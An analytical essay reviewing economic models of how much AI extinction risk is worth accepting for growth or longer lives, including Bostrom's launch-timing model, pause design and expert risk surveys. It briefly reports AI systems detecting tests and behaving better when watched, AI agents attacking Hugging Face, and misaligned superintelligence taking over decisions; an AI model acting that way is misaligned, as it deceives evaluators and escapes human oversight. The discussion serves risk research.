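Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a one-time risk. If a society adopts the AI, either everyone dies at once, with some probability, or consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. The highest risk worth taking is the break-even risk, B/(B + L), where B is what survivors gain from faster growth and L is everything people would have enjoyed without the AI. It is 35% when γ is just above 1, 4.9% when γ = 2 and 1.9% when γ = 3.

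Making the AI even more productive would justify little additional risk. In the extreme case, survivors immediately get infinite consumption. With γ = 2, a person's welfare in a year is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so infinite consumption would improve it by only a sixth. If people would otherwise stay at today's living standard forever, they should accept a risk of up to one in seven, or about 14%. But ordinary 2% growth would bring them half of that gain anyway, after discounting for how long it takes, so the break-even risk is 7.1%. With γ = 3, it is 2.6%.

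Economists call welfare *bounded* when it has a ceiling like this. If γ is 1 or less, welfare has no ceiling, and any chance of infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt that we should use γ = 1 to judge gambles this large.

The ceiling may be too low, because economists estimate γ from choices among things that people can already buy. A superintelligence might offer things that no amount of money can buy today, just as nobody could buy an antibiotic in 1800. If those things mattered enough, the ceiling would be higher. Medicine is the most obvious example, and Jones models it separately.

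### How longer lives change the answer

In Jones's model, 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. If the AI also halves that rate, life expectancy doubles to 200, and the break-even risks rise sharply:

| γ | 10% growth only | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The ceiling on welfare limits the benefit of extra income but not of extra years of life. A person can weigh a lower chance of dying from cancer directly against a higher chance of dying in a catastrophe.

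Most of the increase comes from lower mortality. Jones discounts future welfare by 1% a year, plus another 1% because that share of people die each year. At a combined 2%, a steady stream of welfare is worth 1/0.02, or 50 times its annual value. Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5% and raises the stream's value to about 67 times the annual amount. A 25% chance of extinction would bring its expected value back down to 50 times. Longer lives would therefore justify a risk of up to 25% even if the AI made nobody richer.

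When Jones gives the future more weight by lowering the discount rate about one and a half percentage points, the break-even risk for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a future that counts for more. If the AI also halves mortality, the break-even risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

These high figures depend on mortality staying at 1% forever without AI. If human scientists halved it on their own after 50 years, which is the early end of Amodei's range, the 29% figure would fall to about 20% and the 91% figure to about 22%. If they took only 25 years, the 29% figure would fall to about 14%.

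### Paying to lower the risk

The gamble would look better if people could make it safer first. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much a country should spend to make it less dangerous.

If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than annual US output per person of about $85,000. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them.

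How much the country should spend also depends on how much the money would reduce the risk. In Jones's main example, there is a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output, or more than $13,000 per person, every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

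Nobody knows how much a given sum spent on safety would reduce the risk, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of output, and in about two thirds of the simulations it was at least 1%. In the remaining third, it was almost always zero. Spending isn't worthwhile if the risk is tiny or if safety research does little to reduce it. A risk of 0.1% would be too small to justify any spending under the main example's other assumptions.

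Jones gives no weight to future generations in these results. Counting just one future generation, the same size as the present population, raises the figure in the main example from 15.8% to 29.5%. This argument is much more robust than the ones about whether to build AI, because people who expect AI to go well and people who expect a disaster could both accept it. But it assumes that the money goes to work that reduces the danger. A company could label work as safety research when it mainly makes its products more capable, which would leave the risk unchanged.

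### A much lower limit

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are far more cautious than Jones about whether to build AI at all. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and that takes over the most important decisions. In their analysis, the AI could be misaligned from the start, or it could be well aligned at first but unable to correct its goals when circumstances change. In the second case, extinction might come decades after the takeover.

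In their main example, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. A benevolent planner, an imaginary decision maker who wants the best for everyone, would accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction in exchange for that growth. The planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away. If the annual risk of extinction kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would essentially never go ahead with the AI.

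In some cases, no gain in growth is enough to justify the risk. With γ = 2 and a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction, the planner refuses to build the AI at every growth rate and discount rate tested. With γ = 1, the planner in the main example would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction.

These results differ from Jones's because of both risk aversion and the value placed on life. Risk aversion alone can't explain the gap, since Jones's planner accepts 4.9% with γ = 2. Growiec and Prettner set welfare at zero for someone at a bare minimum level of consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption when γ = 1.5, while Jones uses six years. Using six in Growiec and Prettner's main example, with nothing else changed, raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%.

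Six better reflects how people behave, because it matches the sums governments use to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. The higher figure might suit someone who thinks humanity's survival matters far more than the combined value of individual lives. But that is an ethical judgment, and someone who holds it should argue for it openly rather than build it into the choice of a minimum income.

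Their argument for spending more on safety holds up better. Even with γ = 1, they find that people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure would still be about 80%. These figures are less strange than they look, because at 30% growth people living on an eighth of their income would regain their old standard of living in about seven years. But they depend on growth that fast arriving and continuing.

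### If standing still is dangerous too

Jones's models assume that humanity would be safe from extinction without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop that assumption. Nuclear weapons, for example, would still pose some danger even if all research stopped. If technology stopped advancing and existing technology carried a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving for a century, a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years, and almost no chance of surviving for 10,000.

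In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish two kinds of risk. *State risk* comes from existing technology and builds up for as long as the dangerous situation lasts. *Transition risk* comes from developing new technology.

Faster growth can reduce state risk by shortening the time people spend at each dangerous stage and by making them rich enough to want more protection. The annual risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, as some economists think pollution does when countries get richer. In the 2024 model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, which means that extra consumption quickly loses value as people get richer. This rapid loss of value makes a rich society willing to spend money on safety, and it also leads Jones's planner to refuse most gambles for wealth.

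The effect of faster technological progress on humanity's chance of long-term survival can be small. In one simulation, that chance is about 65%, and jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises it by 0.7 percentage points.

Transition risk makes the effect of speed less predictable. In Jones's model, each advance carries a fixed risk, so making the same advances sooner doesn't change the total risk. If running many experiments at once is disproportionately dangerous, perhaps because inspectors can't keep up, faster progress increases the total. In that case, according to a passage from the 2025 version quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), there may be a best speed, above which growth becomes more dangerous. That speed is still greater than zero as long as existing technology poses any risk.

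2PM concludes that caution should mean steering development rather than slowing it. That goes too far if it means building superintelligence as fast as possible, because the best speed could be above zero but still slower than the present one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also write about technology as a whole, and they point out that promoting vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well do more good than speeding up or slowing down everything. A society could likewise keep growing without building a superintelligence.

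The argument does support building a superintelligence if it would end other dangers. A single 5% risk of extinction equals about 51 years of a 0.1% annual risk. Someone who cared only about survival should take the 5% gamble if it would end that annual risk more than 51 years sooner than anything else could, and should otherwise refuse. In Jones's model with γ = 2, an AI that brought 10% growth and removed a 0.1% annual risk would justify an extinction risk of up to about 9.6%, nearly twice the original 4.9%. But the AI might also create new dangers, for example by making it easier to design a pathogen.

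The claim that wealth brings safety also assumes that someone will spend the wealth on safety. Carl Shulman, quoted in a comment under the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, criticized the first version of the paper for treating policy on these risks as a collective decision by the whole world to maximize welfare. In practice, a company may keep the profits from a dangerous system while everyone shares the risk, and a government may go ahead because it expects a rival to. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that sufficiently bad policy could reverse their result. Their argument for faster growth is therefore weakest where competition is most intense. Anthropic accelerated while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown, which suggests that AI development is such a case.

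### A tenth of humanity, or a tenth of a chance of losing everyone

Jones treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. For an individual who doesn't know who will die, both mean a 10% chance of death. The two are also equally bad for society in the model, because births are proportional to population. If 10% of people die, every later generation is 10% smaller, so the expected loss is the same as from a 10% chance of no later generations.

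Real populations can recover, as Europe's did after the Black Death. If a disaster killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could have more children and rebuild, but extinction would leave nobody to do so. Growiec and Prettner add that evolution may have made people more willing to risk their own lives than a species should be to risk its existence, since a family or tribe can replace one member who dies. If so, figures based on the risks people accept for themselves, such as the $10 million value of a life, would understate how much a society should pay to avoid extinction.

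Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that counting it as worse could lower the acceptable risk. With γ = 2, counting the loss as three times as large would reduce the break-even risk from 4.9% to 1.7% if the AI only made people richer, and from 29% to 12% if it also halved mortality.

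## How much risk longer lives could justify, and whether to wait

Jones found that an AI that halved mortality would justify far more risk than one that only made people richer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a superintelligence that helps doctors stop people from aging, which would be a much larger gain. He counts years of life and leaves out money.

Bostrom compares humanity's choice about superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. Without surgery, she may live for several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. Surgery could kill her on the operating table, but if it works she gains many healthy years. Her best choice depends on how ill she is, how good the extra years would be and whether a more skillful surgeon will soon be available. Some opponents of superintelligence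 compare building it to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is the wrong comparison, because people who refuse to play roulette stay safe, while about 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, though over the next several decades.

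He takes a *person-affecting view*, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist. Extinction therefore counts only as the death of everyone now alive.

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, readers objected to its surgery comparison. One commenter pointed out that failed surgery kills only the patient. Jan Kulveit, who wrote about gradual disempowerment, objected that in the comparison a planner decides when to operate and the patient's wishes play no part. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to analyze the tradeoffs.

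### From 40 years to 1,400

Life expectancy worldwide is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom estimates that the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in any year. If medicine could keep everyone at that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

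Suppose a launch would kill everyone at once with probability P and otherwise bring these longer lives. Expected remaining life is then (1 − P) × 1,400 years, compared with 40 years if nobody ever launches. Launching raises life expectancy if:

P < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

This is the break-even risk B/(B + L) again, with a gain B of 1,360 years and a loss L of 40. If a superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect to live 60 more years instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 20/(20 + 40), or 33%.

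The general version uses the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, m0 and m1, and the quality of a year of life before and after, q0 and q1:

P < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the 33% limit would rise to 67%, but the 97% limit would rise only to 98.6%.

The 97% figure also drew criticism. In a footnote, Bostrom says that P can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter on the forum version objected that, on this reading, killing 97% of people at random so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would count as a slight improvement, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42, yet almost everyone would find it horrible.

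Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to say the formula makes a 97% risk acceptable. The formula shows only that life expectancy would rise, and does not account for who gets the extra years or whether the thousandth year is worth as much as the first. He added that killing a random group of people may differ morally from letting technology advance. This second reply is less convincing, because launching a superintelligence is also an act, and whoever does it knows the risk.

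The formula also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Another commenter worried about a superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people who kept everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant living 1,400 years that were as bad as the 1,400 years after success would be good, the highest tolerable risk would fall from 97% to 49%. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the highest tolerable chance of *misalignment* could be above the highest tolerable chance of extinction.

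### When another year of waiting pays

The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the most realistic option, which is to wait while researchers make the system safer. A year's delay lowers the launch risk, but a share m0 of the population dies during that year, and each of those people loses a 1 − P chance of a very long life. The others at least get to live through the year, which is worth m1, or 1/1,400, of a successful launch. Waiting therefore pays as long as:

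yearly fall in P > m0 × (1 − P) − m1

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of itself each year. In the first year it drops by five percentage points, to 45%. The loss from waiting that year is 2.5% × 50% − 0.07%, or about 1.2 points, so people should wait. Each later year of waiting removes less risk and loses more, because the people who die that year miss a better chance of success. The gain and the loss are equal, at about two points a year, when the risk has fallen to 18.6%.

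Bostrom gives a formula for the best launch time, which follows from the same rule. With p0 as the starting risk and r as the continuous rate at which it falls:

t = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the best wait is 9.4 years. In the model, about 21% of the people alive at the start would die during the wait. Waiting would still raise the average person's chance of reaching the longer life from 50% to 64%, and their expected remaining life from 700 years to about 910.

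The forum version includes a table of waiting times with the same 9.4 years. Some of its other results appear below, along with the risk at which the formula recommends launching:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
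| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Fast progress makes waits short because the work is soon done, and very slow progress often makes them pointless. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but still useful. (The forum table has one misprint, which a commenter found by rebuilding the model. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the wait should be about 31 years instead of 14.3.)

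The model's death rate is a more important weakness. To give people 40 more years on average, the model assumes that 2.5% of them die every year, starting immediately. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76% of the world's population. Many people alive today are young, so deaths among them will be much rarer over the next few years than in later decades, and fewer people would die during a short delay than the model assumes. If the death rate stayed at 0.76%, the best wait in the main example would be about 20 years, and the launch risk would be about 6%. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the best wait is somewhere between 9 and 20 years. Bostrom's own reasoning therefore supports longer delays than his tables give.

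### Impatience, better lives and caution

Like Jones, Bostrom tries discounting the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an expected 40 years of life are worth about 18 years today, and an expected 1,400 are worth only about 33. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one next year.

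Discounting also makes longer waits worthwhile. In the main example, it lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, discounting would change Bostrom's advice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

A better life after the launch shortens the wait instead. The 11.3-year wait would shrink to 6.7 years if each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, and to 4.1 years if each were ten times as good. But even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify an immediate launch in this example. People would care only about their chance of getting there, and waiting about three and a half years would improve that chance enough to make up for the deaths and the delay.

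The calculations so far treat twice as many years as twice as valuable. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, even with $10,000 added, so Bostrom also tries a version in which each additional year adds less value. He sets γ, which controls how quickly that value declines, at 0.26, making a doubled life about 1.67 times as good. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, this change lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4 and lowers the launch risk from about 25% to 21%.

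This γ, which comes from research in health economics, is much lower than the values of 1 to 3 that Jones used because it measures how people value extra years instead of extra consumption. Nobody has ever had to choose between lifespans of centuries, so we can't be confident that this figure applies to them.

### Who should want an early launch

People have an average of 40 years left to live, but the best launch date is very different for those with much less or more time. In the main example, someone with ten years left would do best if the launch came after about four months, at a 48% risk. Someone with 60 years left would do best to wait almost 13 years, until the risk had fallen to 13%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. They have less to lose, and many of them can't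 wait for the risk to fall.

Bostrom argues that the best launch date would be earlier still under *prioritarianism*, the ethical view that gives extra weight to helping the worst-off. He finds that people in poor countries, though younger on average, have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

How long it is best to wait depends on what makes a person badly off. If it is having few years left, the old deserve extra weight and the best wait is shorter. Others might say that about 70 years is a full life and that the real misfortune is dying before then. In that case, the young deserve more weight, extra centuries are worth much less, and the best wait is considerably longer.

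Bostrom rejects this "full cup" view. He thinks late years seem less valuable mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and pain, which a superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but it doesn't measure how much anyone would value a 900th year.

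The argument from priority also assumes that the worst-off would get the treatment. A commenter on the forum version noted that the calculations give everyone a longer life and listed reasons this might not happen, including cost, national borders and capture by elites. If only 1% of people got the extra years, average life expectancy would still rise to about 54, and the limit on risk would be 25%. But the other 99% would have faced that risk without gaining any extra years, and they would probably include the world's poorest people.

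### Hurrying to the harbor

So far the risk has fallen at a steady rate. Bostrom expects progress to be uneven, because researchers can learn much more once they have the actual system to study. They could test it under controlled conditions, increase its abilities slowly and use it to help with the safety work. He calls this a "safety windfall" and divides the time after the system first exists into four periods:

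| Period after the system exists | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% |
| Next year | 25% |
| Next five years | 5% or 10% |
| After that | 2% |

Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year until the system is ready in five years. The risk would then be about 39%. It would drop to 27% after a pause of 3.6 months and to 20% a year later. In the model, the best time to launch is after that full pause of 1.3 years. The first 3.6 months would reduce the risk as much as seven more years at the earlier pace.

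If people could also choose when the system arrived, the best choice in the model would be to build it immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26%. Launching five years earlier would justify six extra percentage points of extinction risk. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should develop the capability quickly and then be ready to pause before deploying it fully.

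The case for hurrying depends heavily on the windfall, and nobody has measured how large it would be. Bostrom chose the percentages to illustrate the idea. Having the real system also doesn't guarantee that people will learn from it in time, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The model assumes that the only harm from faster development is the loss of safety work people would have done in the meantime. If rushing also made the systems more dangerous, the best plan could be to slow down earlier.

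### Launching when the tests say so

Developers who fix a date in advance can't act on what they learn while they wait. Bostrom therefore builds a version of his model in which they don't know how dangerous their system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. The developers test the system each time safety work removes another 20% of the remaining risk, and the probability that it fails a test equals its risk at that time.

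Even a crude test like this is informative. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a 10% risk or an 80% risk, so the average risk is 45%. A system with the 10% risk passes the test 90% of the time, and one with the 80% risk passes 20% of the time. After one pass, the chance that the system carries the 80% risk falls from 50% to 18%, and the average risk falls to about 23%.

Testing can justify a longer or a shorter wait, depending on the scenario. If the system is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average launch risk from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk, because systems that keep passing tests are launched sooner. The overall benefit of testing is below 4% in every scenario, partly because Bostrom assumes that the tests are infrequent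 and weak.

Real tests may be even weaker than those in the model, where a more dangerous system fails more often. Recent AI systems often detect tests and behave better as a result, so a dangerous system might pass every time. Developers who trusted those results would launch sooner than they should.

### Other ways to live longer

Many commenters objected that the model left out other possible ways to extend life, such as ordinary medicine or AI well short of superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that these alternatives would matter a great deal. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, by which time the risk would be minimal. Most people now alive could then expect to live to see the launch.

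Smaller gains in lifespan would also justify a longer wait. If other medicine raised average remaining life from 40 years to 80, the best wait in the main example would rise from 9.4 years to about 15, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 10%. This gives supporters of tool AI a further argument, because every medical advance from a safer system reduces the harm done by waiting.

One commenter complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such medicine is. Bostrom replied that progress in extending life has been slow, though AI might speed it up before superintelligence arrives. He also discussed cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. He thinks existing methods have at least a fair chance of preserving people well enough, but very few people sign up. The complaint still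 stands, because the model includes no estimate of how likely the most reassuring alternative to a risky launch is.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and lists more than a dozen ways this might happen. Some come from bad timing. If a pause starts too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If campaigners call for a pause and are ignored, and no disaster follows, people may stop believing later warnings.

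Other problems come from enforcement. Development could continue in secret or move to less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security could shift it from companies to armies. Countries might cheat on an international agreement or go to war over accusations of cheating. Preventing this might require a system of control that pushes the world toward totalitarianism. Rules could also slow useful products with paperwork without reducing the main danger.

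Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause on building AI, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. In the meantime, people would still face the dangers of existing AI without help from anything better. A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom suggests this could happen if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, since each new group may prefer to leave the launch to the next.

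Campaigning risks radicalizing some supporters, drawing governments' attention to the technology's military value, or leading AI companies to unite against safety researchers. But Bostrom allows that even an unsuccessful campaign could bring more money for safety work.

A commenter on the forum version replied that many of these are problems with a pause that fails, and so are reasons to design a better one. That is fair, but anyone who campaigns for a pause has to consider the kind of pause they are likely to get. The commenter also observed that some of the harms, such as competition between countries, are happening even without a pause.

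Bostrom most favors a pause in which a leading company uses up its lead over its rivals. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months. That might cover the first 3.6 months of his windfall, but not the 1.3 years that his model often recommends. A longer pause would need an agreement between rivals or government action, which brings back many of the problems on his list. He does think the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centers stood idle.

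### What people want, and what they might read into it

The model measures a good outcome by the length and quality of people's lives. Kulveit objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy, the world to continue and the society around them to make sense. In the paper, Bostrom addresses people's concern for their families. Grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one for their parents, and he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. On the forum, he added that AI could help people understand the world, and that most people can't explain the devices they use now. He left people's wish for humanity to survive for a separate analysis, which he said he might never write.

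Another commenter tested how much that omission matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait would rise from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall to about 6%. Those people could still expect to live for 1,008 years, down from 1,120. Even a little concern for future generations would therefore overturn the advice to hurry in this case.

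Häggström thinks the model is wrong even about what people want for themselves. He predicts that if you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would find the question absurd, and certainly wouldn't answer 20% or 95%. He says it would be paternalistic for an advocate of the model to reply that people are confused about their own interests. He offers no survey to support his prediction, but the burden of proof falls mainly on the people who would impose the risk, and the model contains no evidence that people want to take it.

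Häggström also says that the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares. He accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way out, since Bostrom can answer any challenge to the reckless-sounding conclusions by saying that the calculations only show where one ethical view leads. A forum commenter, habryka, similarly complained that Bostrom states some conclusions without the necessary "if". For example, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only for someone who counts nobody but the living. He also writes in the paper that it is "clear" that our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but calls this "plausible" in the forum version.

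Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his own considered position. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics, worth examining separately, and says the paper's title makes its limited scope clear. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper loosely to argue for acceleration, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

The paper says that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy. But it offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" to readers who want a practical conclusion, and that slogan is easier to repeat than the assumptions behind it. The second half is easier to defend, because a pause just before deployment makes sense on nearly every set of assumptions in which the risk is substantial and studying the finished system would reduce it. Hurrying to reach that point makes sense only if the windfall is real, the developers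 can stop there, and the extra risk to later generations is given no weight.

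## Which risk estimates to use, and whose interests and consent count

Jones invented his annual risks to illustrate a tradeoff, and Bostrom tries starting risks from 1% to 99% without saying which is right. Anyone using their formulas to make a decision has to supply a probability of catastrophe and decide whose lives to count. The formulas also don't account for whether the people who would face the risk have agreed to it.

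### What panels of experts expect

Some of the most useful recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025), whose 339 members from industry, academia and policy answer questions about AI every month. In May and June 2026, its organizers asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

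| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Such a catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people, but survivors might recover, so the risk of extinction must be lower than these figures. The experts answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled. Both events make the second row more relevant than it seemed in June.

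Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report much higher estimates. They surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. For 18 of 24 types of risk, the experts estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments took no extra precautions. Their highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design.

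But here a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion in damage. Someone could expect several catastrophes of that size and still think extinction very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues say their numbers summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

A 2023 survey asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 AI researchers who answered this version of the question gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific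 American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. When researchers could describe their worries in their own words, they mostly raised more immediate social problems (Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). But a researcher can worry most about those problems and still see a 5% chance of extinction.

### Irving's coin flip

Some people who work on AI safety give much higher estimates. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10% (Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the chance of extinction was at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

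Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, goes further. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (October 2026), he put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He chose this rough figure because several fundamental debates about AI safety remain open, and he doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course.

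Irving had given more of his reasons in June, when Reed (2026) interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. AI companies plan to train models to have good character, have models help supervise other models, and watch closely for bad behavior. Irving thinks this could work, but he worries that all the evidence comes from models that are still weaker than people in important ways. He expects a "phase shift" once models surpass their supervisors.

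Irving's example is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things, and it was fairly good at this. But that behavior didn't carry over when they taught it to write poetry, and it readily wrote horrible racist poems. Irving recalls sketching this disagreement on blackboards with Amodei around 2018, when Amodei expected a model trained on good behavior to keep behaving well as it grew.

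Sparrow's developers could see the poems and retrain it. Irving argues that a serious enough failure in a superintelligence might leave no chance to correct it, whereas a company whose new model turns out to be weak can always try again.

This is a good argument for being very unsure, but not for 50% in particular. Someone who knew equally little might start from the fact that predictions of extinction from technology have so far been wrong, and end up at 2%. Ball (2026) is more dismissive in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calling extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Companies may well benefit from making their products sound powerful, but that explains less about the view of Irving, who now runs research at a nonprofit and wants development to pause.

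### Why the estimates are so far apart

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the estimates measure. As Grey and Segerie point out, "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe. The periods differ too, since Hubinger's estimate covers ten years and the panel's runs to 2100. Wording also affects the answers to questions on the same subject. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that two ways of asking when machines could take over human work produced median dates more than 69 years apart.

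Estimates also depend on who answers. The median answer was around 50% among the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked nearly the same question. People who attend such events or make a career of AI risk are not a random sample.

The remaining disagreement is real. In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in 2025 and since revised, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down arguments by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. They then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found that the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs.

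The contradictions came mainly from different forecasts and causal beliefs. For example, Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, considers the danger overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. They agree about what AI can do today and that extinction would be unacceptable, but LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as AI improves, much as spam filters followed spam, whereas Yampolskiy expects no second chance after a failure. In a debate about AI companions, by contrast, both sides accepted the evidence that a chatbot reduced loneliness but disagreed about whether comfort from a machine was what people needed.

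Podcast guests are a narrow sample, and the language models had to fill in many premises that speakers left unstated, though two human coders checked the results for 30 speakers. An earlier experiment supports the conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who discussed their disagreements. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the skeptics' 0.12%. Koçak and colleagues note that months of discussion produced little convergence.

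### Using a number nobody can check

Nobody can check estimates of the risk of human extinction the way we can check a weather forecaster's, by counting how often it rains on days with a 30% forecast. Extinction hasn't happened, and if it did, nobody would be left to check the estimates.

Survival would not help us much in choosing between forecasters either. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction in the next decade and another gives 0.1%, and we consider them equally credible. If humanity survives the decade, the first forecaster's credibility falls only from 50% to about 47%, because both thought survival was likely. A good record on other questions helps more, but someone who predicts elections well may have no special insight into how a superintelligence would behave.

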